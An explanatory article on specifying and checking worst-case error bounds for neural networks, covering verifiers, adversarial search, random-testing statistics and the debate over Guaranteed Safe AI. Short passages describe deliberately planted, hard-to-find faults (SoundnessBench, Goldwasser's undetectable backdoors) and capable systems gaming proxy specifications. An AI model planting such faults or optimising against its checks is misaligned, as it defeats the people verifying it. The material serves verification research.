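# Worst-case error bounds for neural networks: setting an allowed error and checking outputs and internal values against it

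## What a worst-case error requirement says

A worst-case error requirement sets a limit on a neural network's error that must hold for every allowed input. It has to specify a reference to compare the network with, the set of allowed inputs, and the largest acceptable error, called the tolerance and written ε. Most testing of neural networks is less strict. Developers run the network on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training, and report an average, such as the mean error or the share of correct answers. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, trace the statistical justification for this practice to the assumption that every example comes independently from one unknown distribution, and they consider it insufficient in domains with critical safety constraints.

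### A network as a function

A neural network is a function evaluated layer by layer. Layer l multiplies a list of numbers xₗ₋₁ by a table of weights Wₗ, adds a list of constants bₗ (the biases), and applies a fixed nonlinear function h to each result, giving xₗ = h(Wₗxₗ₋₁ + bₗ). The last layer usually leaves out h. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the examples. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations.

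The most important nonlinear function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the function computed by a network built from ReLUs is also made of straight pieces, joined at corners without jumps.

A very small network already shows most of the difficulties. It has one input x. The first layer uses the weights 1 and −1 with no biases, which gives the activations ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second layer adds them up:

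f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

For x = −0.4 the activations are 0 and 0.4, and the output is 0.4. Suppose someone wants to use this network as a low-compute approximation of g(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1. At x = −0.4 the reference value is 0.16, so the error is 0.24.

### Worst-case error and average error

Write D for the set of allowed inputs, the input domain, and d for the chosen way of measuring distance between two outputs (for single numbers, the absolute difference will do). The worst-case error of f against g is

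E = sup over x in D of d(f(x), g(x)).

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no error in D exceeds. When f and g are continuous and D is a closed, bounded set, some input attains it, so the supremum is a maximum. The requirement is E ≤ ε. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses the same condition with different notation, for networks that imitate a physical system. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses a slightly more general form, in which an input may have several reference answers and the error at that input is the distance to the farthest of them.

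In the small example, the error at x is |x| − x². It is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = ±1/2. The mean error over the interval is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.167. With a tolerance of 0.2, the network fails the requirement because its maximum error is above the tolerance, even though its mean error is below it.

Engineers who distrust averages often report a high percentile instead, for example the level that the error exceeds on only 1% of inputs. That helps here. The error exceeds a level t on a fraction √(1 − 4t) of the interval, which puts the 99th percentile at 0.249975, almost exactly the worst case. But the agreement depends on the error curve being smooth and broad at its peak, and a ReLU network need not oblige. Three more ReLUs are enough to spoil it:

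b(x) = 1000 · [ReLU(x − 0.799) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.8) + ReLU(x − 0.801)].

This function is zero up to 0.799, climbs to 1 at x = 0.8, drops back to zero at 0.801 and stays there. Adding it to f gives a network that differs from f on a thousandth of the interval.

| Error against x² on [−1, 1] | Without the bump | With the bump |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1667 | 0.1672 |
| 99th percentile | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
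| Worst case | 0.25 | 1.16 |

The worst-case error has more than quadrupled, while the other two figures have hardly changed. A bump of height h and half-width w raises the mean by hw/2, so a bump of height 100 and half-width 0.00001 raises the mean by the same 0.0005 but pushes the worst error past 100. A small mean error therefore doesn't guarantee any limit on the worst error without further information about the network, such as how steeply its output can rise.

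The example b is contrived, but ordinary training produces similar defects. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 random samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its mean error was 0.0028 and its worst error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much. Their proof also relies mainly on narrow bumps, because a bump can lie between the sample points, where no learning algorithm can detect it.

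Including the largest error in the training objective helps, but it does not prove a worst-case bound. The training method in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* minimises the mean error plus a small multiple of the largest error in each batch of sampled inputs. This covers only the sampled inputs, and the paper treats proving the bound as a separate, harder task.

### Who needs such a requirement

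The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises a left turn, a right turn or no action. Its designers had computed the advice in advance and stored it as a table of scores, which took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced the table with a 2.4 MB network. The network performed well on average. The root-mean-square error of its scores was 0.923, compared with a spread of about 18 in the scores themselves, and its advice differed from the table's in about 2% of states. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it led to fewer near-collisions than the table did. They nonetheless warn that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states.

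Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed how much room that left. They examined a prototype that splits the table among 45 small networks, and they made things easy for it: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, an intruder that flies straight. Their search usually found a collision course in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back in. Random simulation under the same assumptions turned up about 17 unsafe encounters per 1.5 million when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 per 1.5 million when their altitudes were converging. The usual risk score compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, so it can improve even as the system causes some collisions of its own. (Bak and Tran looked for collisions, and did not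 measure the distance between networks and table. Their result refutes the safety of the whole system, which is what the table was for.)

Power grid operators must repeatedly find the cheapest generator settings that keep every voltage and every line within its limits, and a network can propose settings far faster than a conventional solver. The limits apply to each line separately, so one line can overheat even when the average over the grid is good. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems for checking whether the worst violation of such limits stays within an acceptable tolerance. In another set from the same competition, a network predicts where a database record lies in storage. The prediction error must stay bounded because software that searches only within ε positions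 of the prediction will miss any record that lies farther away.

Worst-case error matters for AI models with very large numbers of users because even a low failure rate can produce many failures. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails badly on one in ten million will fail badly a hundred times a day, even though its average performance is nearly perfect.

In all these fields, another objection to average error is that it depends on the distribution of inputs, which can change. If all of a user's inputs to the bumped network lie between 0.799 and 0.801, the mean error is about 0.66, four times the figure in the table. Berner and colleagues list shifting distributions, scientific computing and security as reasons to want accuracy on every input. In security, an attacker shifts the distribution deliberately by choosing the inputs. The worst-case error over D does not depend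 on how often each input occurs, but D must be wide enough to include the inputs the network will receive.

### Found error, true error, proved bound

Except in toy examples, nobody knows E exactly. What people can do is close in on it from two sides:

largest error found ≤ true worst-case error ≤ proved bound.

The left side comes from running the network. Any allowed input with an error of 0.24 shows that E is at least 0.24, however the input was found. The right side needs an argument that covers every input at once. In the original example, |x| and x² both lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 1. This crude argument gives 0.24 ≤ E ≤ 1, and the true value is 0.25. The output of the network with the bump lies between 0 and 2, so the same reasoning gives 0.24 ≤ E ≤ 2, and the true value is 1.16. The left side is the same in both cases because it comes from the input −0.4,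 which is far from the bump.

More searching can only raise the lower bound on the worst-case error, and better proofs can only lower the upper bound. Dvijotham and colleagues likewise treat verification as a search for the largest violation of a requirement. Their algorithm computes an upper bound on that violation, which is valid whenever one stops the algorithm, though it may be loose.

The largest error found in testing can be far below the proved bound. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for networks trained on grids of up to 793 buses (a bus is a node of the grid), measuring how far the proposed settings exceeded the operating limits. For one network on the largest grid, 5,000 test cases showed no violation of the generators' power limits (0.00 in the normalised units that power engineers use), while the proved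 bound was 38.86. The true worst case lies somewhere between the two, so the test result should not be read as the worst case, nor the bound as a forecast of what the network will do. The paper attributes large bounds like this one to loose approximations in the proof and a time limit of 300 seconds. When a penalty on the proved bound was added to the training objective, the bound for the new network fell to 4.11, with the test result still at 0.00. On the smallest grid, a network trained with the penalty had both a found and a proved violation of 0.00 for the flows on power lines, so its worst case for those flows is known.

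Verification programs, or verifiers, mostly check only whether the error stays within a given tolerance, so Giraud and colleagues narrow the bracket by repeated halving. In the original example, the procedure could start with a lower end of 0 and a generous upper end of 1.2. The verifier would prove that E is at most 0.6 and then that it is at most 0.3, lowering the upper end each time. When checking 0.15, it would return an input that exceeds this limit, such as −0.4, whose error of 0.24 becomes the new lower end. After these three checks, the bracket is 0.24–0.3. If the verifier runs out of time on a check, the procedure raises the lower end anyway so that the search can continue. After that, the lower end is no longer an error that anyone has found, and only the upper end is guaranteed.

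### Proved, refuted, undecided

A check of E ≤ ε can end in three ways. If the proved bound is at most ε, the requirement is proved. If we find an allowed input with an error above ε, that counterexample refutes the requirement. Otherwise, ε lies between the largest error found and the proved bound, and the check is undecided. In the original example, the largest error found is 0.24 and the proved bound is 1, so a tolerance of 0.2 is refuted, a tolerance of 1 is proved, and a tolerance of 0.3 is undecided. The check is also undecided at 0.3 for the network with the bump, although the original network meets that tolerance and the one with the bump badly violates it. Reporting an undecided result as "no problem found" would therefore be a mistake.

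A verification method is sound if it never reports a requirement as met when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict. Dvijotham and colleagues call their method sound but incomplete, because its bound may be too loose to prove a requirement that is true. Complete methods usually rely on branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one until all are settled. This can take a long time. One contributor to VNN-COMP 2026 ran a leading complete verifier on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% of them timed out.

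Soundness is the more important of the two properties, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided result earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, correctly settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Most of these problems concern whether a classifier keeps its label under small changes to the input, so the result is only a rough guide to how well the tool would handle error requirements like the ones above.

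Counterexamples are also easier to check than proofs. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network once on that input. They generally cannot independently confirm a proof, so an unsound one can pass unnoticed if no competing program finds a counterexample. Even so, Ladner and colleagues list at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen programs. α,β-CROWN had one, and the program with the most had 955.

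## Writing the requirement: inputs, reference, distance and tolerance

An error requirement states which inputs it covers, what to compare the output with, how to measure the difference, and how much difference to allow. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of a specification as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. The network meets the specification if Ψ holds for every input that satisfies Φ. Φ defines the covered inputs, and Ψ contains the reference, distance and tolerance.

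### Inputs

The most common choice of inputs is a small region around a known example x₀, containing every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of problems that uses small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers, and lets each number change by up to 1/255, a single step of brightness. Such a region contains up to 3³⁰⁷² ordinary digital images, which is more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵, so a proof covers far more images than any test could. However, these images all look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't carry over to a different photograph of the same object.

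If the network has only a few inputs, the requirement can cover its whole operating range, such as the interval from −1 to 1 in the earlier example. Kaulen and colleagues include two kinds of requirement for networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some let between 2 and 16 readings vary by 5% to 40% around a recorded case. Others set a range for the inputs and require the predicted life to fall within a given range.

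A range for each input allows every combination of values, including impossible ones. If two sensors measure the same speed, the allowed inputs could include one sensor reading 0 km/h and the other 200 km/h, and a counterexample with those readings may not matter in practice. The author can add a condition that the two readings differ by at most 5 km/h, but the guarantee then doesn't cover cases where a broken sensor makes them differ by more.

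Camera images are harder to specify because nobody can write down a formula for "all pictures of a road bending left". Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use an image generator. They train a network to compress driving images into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D to turn z back into an image. They then feed the decoder's output into the driving controller F and check the combined network F(D(z)) over regions of z that each correspond to one control action, such as turning left. To cover bad conditions, they add blurred, rotated, shifted and brightened images to the training data and build new regions from those.

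The guarantee covers only images that the decoder can generate. A real photograph that the decoder cannot reproduce is outside the input domain, even if it looks ordinary to a driver. A generator can also introduce errors. In another problem set from the competition, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a car at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the two distances must nearly agree. If they don't, the second network may have estimated the distance wrongly, or the generator may have put the car in the wrong place.

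### Reference

A formula such as x² is the easiest reference because it gives the correct answer for every input. A table gives answers only at its grid points, so the requirement must also define the correct answers between them, for example by interpolation.

If the correct answer is unavailable but the constraints it must satisfy are known, the error can be defined as the amount by which the output violates them. For example, if a power line can carry at most L and the proposed generator settings would send a flow of p through it, the error is max(0, p − L). This avoids solving the original problem for every input, but it measures only feasibility, so settings that stay within every limit have zero error even if they are needlessly expensive.

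The reference can also be another network. Developers often replace a large network with a smaller one, or store its weights with fewer digits, and want to know how much the new outputs can differ from the old. A proved bound limits that difference, but the copy can still repeat the original's mistakes. If the original is within η of the correct output and the copy is within ε of the original, the copy is within ε + η of the correct output.

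### Distance

With several outputs, the errors e₁, …, eₙ have to become one number. The maximum norm takes the largest, max |eᵢ|, and the Euclidean norm takes √(e₁² + … + eₙ²). The two are tied together by

‖e‖∞ ≤ ‖e‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖e‖∞,

where ‖e‖∞ is the maximum norm and ‖e‖₂ the Euclidean norm. With two outputs the gap is small. With 10,000 outputs, √n is 100. If every output is off by 0.01, the network meets a maximum-norm tolerance of 0.01, but its Euclidean error is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1.

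| Errors over 10,000 outputs | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All off by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 off by 0.1, the rest exact | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| One off by 1, the rest exact | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Euclidean norm is the same in every row. For power lines that each have their own limit, the last row is the dangerous one and the maximum norm is the right measure. If a later step adds up all the outputs, the first row is the worst, because its small errors are all in the same direction and add up to 100. The same tolerance can therefore mean something quite different for a network with 10,000 outputs than for one with ten.

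Relative error, |f − g| / |g|, suits quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, but it can be very large when g is near zero. For the earlier network, which approximates x² by |x|, the relative error is 1/|x| − 1. At x = 0.001 the two values differ by less than 0.001, but the relative error is 999. A common fix is to allow |f − g| ≤ α + β|g|, where α is a fixed allowance for small values and β|g| is a proportional allowance for large ones.

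Many networks produce scores, and the system acts on the best one. Whether errors can change that choice depends on the decision margin, the gap between the best score and the runner-up. If each score is off by at most ε, the choice cannot change as long as the reference margin exceeds 2ε. With reference scores of 5.0 and 4.7, errors of up to 0.1 cannot change the decision, but errors of 0.2 can reverse it by turning the scores into 4.8 and 4.9. A requirement that limits score errors without considering the margin is too strict where the margin is wide and too loose where it is narrow.

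Language models output a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The usual way to compare two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where p is the reference distribution and q the network's. Because p weights the sum, tokens that the reference almost never produces barely count. Suppose the reference gives a dangerous token a probability of one in a billion and the network gives it one in a thousand, scaling the other tokens down to make room. The token has become a million times likelier, yet KL(p‖q) is only about 0.001. Swapping p and q raises the figure to about 0.013, which is still small. Anyone worried about particular tokens should put a limit on their probabilities directly.

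The divergence also adds up over a text. Pinsker's inequality bounds the change in an event's probability by √(KL/2), so with a limit of 0.001 per token, the probability of any event concerning the next token can change by at most 2.2 percentage points. Over 1,000 tokens the total divergence can reach 1, which raises the bound to 71 points.

### Tolerance

The tolerance should come from what the error does downstream. One starts with the harm to be avoided and works back to the network.

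The simplest case is the learned database index, which predicts where a record lies. The width of the search around the predicted position sets the network's tolerance. A wider search allows a larger error but slows each lookup, so choosing the tolerance is both a business and a technical decision.

For a controller, errors accumulate. Suppose that a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of its planned path, that the network's error adds at most ε metres of deviation per step, and that a fraction a of the existing deviation carries over to the next step. Starting from the planned path, the deviation after T steps is at most

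ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹).

For the same network and 1-metre limit, the tolerance depends on a and the number of steps. If a = 0.9, the vehicle corrects itself a little at each step, so the sum never exceeds 10 and the tolerance is 10 cm. If a = 1.1, deviations grow, so the tolerance shrinks as steps are added. Over 10 steps the sum is 15.9 and the tolerance is about 6 cm, while over 50 steps the sum is 1,164 and the tolerance is less than a millimetre.

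The tolerance must also cover other errors. If the tolerance per step is 10 cm and the reference controller can be off by 4 cm, the network may differ from the reference by at most 6 cm.

### The requirement as a search for a counterexample

Verifiers don't take a requirement in the form "for all inputs, the error is at most ε". The standard query language, VNN-LIB, describes a counterexample, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description. If one exists, the query is satisfiable and the requirement is refuted. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the requirement is proved. (Parameshwaran and Wang use the labels the other way round, with "SAT" for a requirement that holds, so it pays to check which convention a paper follows.)

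Take the network f(x) = |x|, the reference x², the interval from −1 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.2. To keep the query simple, one first adds nodes to the network that compute x² and subtract it, so that the output Y is the error itself. Apart from a line stating the language version, the query in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 then looks like this:

```
(declare-network error
  (declare-input  X float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
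(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (> Y[0] 0.2) (< Y[0] -0.2)))
```

The verifier could return X = 0.5, where the error of 0.25 exceeds the tolerance of 0.2. If the tolerance is 0.3 instead, no input violates it, and the requirement is proved.

The author has to negate the requirement by hand, a weakness that *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, "at most 0.2 in either direction" becomes "above 0.2 or below −0.2". Someone who writes "and" instead of "or" is asking for a number that is both above 0.2 and below −0.2. No such number exists, so the verifier correctly finds the query unsatisfiable, and the author reads this as proof that the network meets the requirement. The same thing happens if two input limits contradict each other. A sensible precaution is to run the query once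 with a tolerance so small that any real network should fail.

The choice of distance determines how complicated the last line is. A maximum-norm requirement on 10,000 outputs needs 20,000 simple comparisons joined by "or". A decision requirement needs one comparison for each rival score. The Euclidean norm needs only one comparison but squares every error, and KL divergence requires logarithms. Authors often move such calculations into the network, as with x² above, so the query needs only a simple comparison.

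A query in the original VNN-LIB can also refer to only one network, so when the reference is another network, users have to merge the two into one file before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file is not what anyone deploys, and that merging prevents a verifier from reusing its analysis of one copy of a network when it analyses another. Their new version allows several networks in one query, with a marker for networks that are identical or share the same structure. To compare two networks, the person writing the query declares both, requires their inputs to be equal, and asks for outputs that differ by more than ε. A query can also refer to values inside a network.

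### Three requirements from the 2025 competition

Kaulen and colleagues describe three sets of problems that contain error requirements proper.

For the learned database indexes in NN4Sys, the requirement is a list of paired intervals. Every key in an input interval must produce a position in the corresponding output interval. Depending on the output interval chosen, a pair may guarantee a given tolerance or only approximate it. Suppose the correct positions in one input interval run from 100 to 104 and the tolerance is 10. An output interval from 94 to 110 guarantees the tolerance for every key. An interval from 90 to 114 would allow a prediction of 114 for the record at position 100, an error of 14. Narrower input intervals reduce this discrepancy but add more pairs to check. The original index uses a tree of networks, in which one network's prediction selects the next. Verifiers could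 not conveniently handle this selection, so the contributors trained one larger network to do the whole job, and any proof applies to that replacement rather than the original tree.

In LinearizeNN the network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that control an image generator. Someone has approximated the controller by a set of linear models, each valid in its own region, and the requirement in each region is

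Ax + b + Uₗ ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + Uᵤ,

where Ax + b is the linear model and Uₗ and Uᵤ are the lower and upper margins. Since the limits move with the input, and the query format made that hard to express, the contributors routed the inputs around the network to its output and added a linear layer there. The reference in this case is a simplification of the network. A proof says nothing about whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway. It permits an engineer to study the aircraft's motion with the linear model plus its margins in place of the network, and the narrower the margins, the more that study can establish.

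The third set, ml4acopf, contains the power-grid problems mentioned earlier. It adds a second component to each network that calculates how far the network's proposal violates the power balance at each node and the limits on lines, generators and voltage. The inputs are small variations on a demand pattern that has a feasible solution. The requirement is that the violation stays below a threshold.

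The contributors set the size of the changes and the threshold by experiment. They ran projected gradient descent, a simple attack that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the violation and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. They adjusted both numbers according to how easily the attack succeeded, and it fails on the published problems.

Setting the threshold this way makes sense for a competition, since organisers learn little about verifiers from a problem that a simple attack solves. But it is an odd way to choose a tolerance, because the threshold depends on the strength of the attack and the quality of the network, not on how much overload the grid can withstand. Suppose the attack finds overloads of up to 2% in one network and 20% in another. With thresholds just above these figures, both networks would withstand the attack, and a verifier might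 then prove both requirements. If the lines can safely carry 5% too much, only the first result is reassuring. "Verified" alone therefore doesn't mean that the possible overload is safe, but the proof does establish a true upper limit on the violation, which a grid engineer can compare with what the equipment can bear.

The contributors selected the photographs mentioned earlier in a similar way, removing those on which an attack succeeded and those on which a basic verification method could already prove the network safe. The share of the remaining photographs on which a tool proves the network safe is therefore not an estimate of how often the network is safe overall.

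### Can harm be written as a requirement?

All these requirements concern the numbers a network outputs. People care about the effects of those outputs, and researchers disagree about how much of those effects can be specified in a checkable form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a verifier with a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The requirement then covers outcomes in the world, to the extent that the world model predicts them correctly.

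The tolerance can be a probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and compares an upper bound on its probability with an acceptable level. Martinez Suñe made the same point against Andrew Dickson, who thought the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans want in every context. Engineers routinely write rules against collisions for robots. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but checking it would require a reliable way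 to read the system's beliefs.

Someone writing a requirement can use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies tend to fail once a capable system optimises against them. Worst-case checking doesn't protect against this, because a verifier searches for inputs that violate the proxy requirement and will never report one that satisfies it but still leads to harm. Learning the specification from examples has the same weakness. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) builds regions of harmful text from examples to verify filters for language models, but its certificates don't cover kinds of harm missing from the examples. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that preference data and written principles only shift the problem to the specification.

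Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that there are gaps between the property people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. On this view, adding a world model shifts the difficulty without removing it, because someone must then show that the model matches the world.

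DNA synthesis machines became the test case. Dalrymple and colleagues had listed, among the easy early targets, machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson replied that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level, and Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

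The advocates had two answers, both in the discussion around Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the machine would refuse everything else, so it would not have to judge safety itself. Ammann suggested a deliberately cautious test that would forbid a sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

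Omohundro seems to offer a compromise between the two sides. A list gives the machine a requirement as precise as any in this section and leaves the hard question of what is dangerous to the board. Ammann's test puts more of the biology into the specification, but it covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a poison would pass.

In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be both sound and informative. He also objected that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when arguing that they are necessary. The objection has force because Ammann concedes in her reply that safe chatbots are a poor fit, since natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. She thinks the approach suits power grids, supply chains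 and critical software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise holds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

The advocates have since moved towards things they can specify. ARIA, the British research agency that funds Dalrymple's programme, announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would build general tools for mathematical assurance, with a verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading test case. It attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty with specifications. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes having networks write ordinary programs with proofs, then deploying the programs instead of the networks. His reported success rates range from 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language. Hatfield-Dodds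 also likes the idea of verified software, but denies that it can replace work on the safety of the networks themselves.

The wording of requirements matters more when AI systems produce proofs in bulk. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 plan, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, because people will still have to read these. She suggests that a requirement could, for example, set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Somebody must still choose the limit, and the plan funds research on how the people who would bear the risk can take part.

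## Testing: what searches and samples can and cannot show

The way to check a requirement that takes the least computation is to run the network on allowed inputs and measure the errors. Developers can search for inputs that violate the requirement, using each result to decide where to look next, or they can draw inputs at random. With either method, a single violation proves that the network fails the requirement. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence that the network meets it, and what developers can conclude depends on how they chose the inputs.

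### Searching for a bad input

The standard search is projected gradient descent, the attack that the contributors of the power-grid problems used to set their thresholds. It uses the gradient of the error, a list with one number per input that gives the rate at which the error rises as that input increases. Backpropagation, which developers also use in training, computes the whole list with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Estimating the list by nudging one input at a time would take 3,072 extra runs for a photograph made of 3,072 numbers.

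The search goes as follows:

1. Pick a random starting input in the domain D.
2. Compute the error and its gradient there.
3. Move the input a small step in the direction that increases the error. When D is a range for each input, a common choice is to change every number by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a number has left its allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
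5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, keeping the largest error seen. Then restart from a new random input.

(The word "descent" comes from versions that minimise a safety margin instead of maximising an error.)

Suppose the network f(x) = |x| must match the reference x² to within a tolerance of 0.2. For positive x the error is x − x² and its gradient is 1 − 2x. A search that starts at 0.1 and moves by 0.2 times the gradient at each step reaches 0.26 and then 0.356, where the errors are 0.192 and 0.229. The second error exceeds the tolerance, so the requirement is refuted after two steps. Each further step removes 40% of the remaining distance to the peak at 0.5, and after ten steps in total the error is within 0.00001 of the true maximum of 0.25.

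Gradient search works best when the error rises along the path to the failure. Suppose the error is the average of ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.95. A gradient search that raises every input by 0.1 per step, capped at 1, brings them all to 1 in at most ten steps from any starting point. If all ten inputs are instead drawn uniformly at random, the error exceeds the tolerance with probability 0.5¹⁰/10!, or about 3 in 10 billion.

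Whoever finds a bad input should run it again on the program they care about. Agate, which finished last in the 2026 verification competition, lost points partly because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it returned. Rounding can also matter when the error barely exceeds the tolerance. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region. If its output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that returned it still got its points, but the near miss no longer counted against a competing tool that had reported a proof.

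### What a failed search leaves open

The same search fails on the network with the narrow bump at 0.8. Outside the interval from 0.799 to 0.801, the bump's three ReLU terms add up to zero, so the gradient is the same as it would be without the bump. Starting from 0.1, the search climbs to 0.5 and finds an error of 0.25, when the true worst case is 1.16. A random restart lands inside the bump once in a thousand tries. Even then, the slope is about 1,000, so the next step overshoots the whole interval, the projection puts the input back at one end, and the search climbs toward a peak of 0.25 again. It detects the large error inside the bump only because step 5 keeps the largest error seen along the way.

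In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained faults of this kind into small classifiers with 10 to 75 inputs. In each of 260 regions, they picked a random point near a corner and trained the network to misclassify it, but to classify correctly any points that projected gradient descent found around it. To reduce the conflict between these two aims, they required the wrong class to lead by only 0.01, because a larger lead made the planted point easier to find.

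They then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks. In 206 of the 260 regions, nothing turned up. That is five million gradient steps per region, in networks with a known counterexample in every one. (The purpose was to test verifiers: if a verifier reports a proof for such a region, it has a bug.)

The planted points lie very close to correctly classified ones. In one network with 25 inputs, where each input could move by 0.5 in either direction, the average distance was 0.00026. A cube extending that far from a planted point in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the region of allowed inputs. The area of wrong answers may extend further in some directions, so the cube gives only a rough estimate of its size.

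Other methods can still find such points. The 2025 competition included 50 problems built on the same idea. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN refuted all of them, NeuralSAT refuted 30, and CORA refuted none. But searches that only query the network are not reliable in general. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant faults that no efficient search can find by querying it.

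### What random samples support

Random testing does support a precise claim, provided that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a random input has an error above ε. The chance of seeing no failure in N draws is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN).

If the failure rate is 3/N or more, the chance that N independent random tests all pass is at most e⁻³, just under 0.05. So after N tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

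| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the failure rate is 3/N or higher, at most 5% of such test runs come out clean. So a developer who tests twenty bad networks and keeps whichever one passes has a good chance of keeping a bad one. A developer who finds a failure, retrains the network and tests it on the same inputs can't use the formula either, because those inputs have influenced the network. The rate applies only to the distribution the test inputs came from.

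A similar calculation gives an upper limit on a percentile of the error. Each draw stays at or below the 95th percentile with probability 0.95, so all 59 draws do so with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. The largest of 59 errors is therefore above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The same confidence takes 299 draws for the 99th percentile and 2,995 for the 99.9th. Conformal inference extends this kind of counting to networks with many outputs.

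Neither statement concerns the maximum error. For the network with the bump, 299 random draws miss the bump about three times in four. When they do, the largest error they find is close to 0.25, less than a quarter of the maximum.

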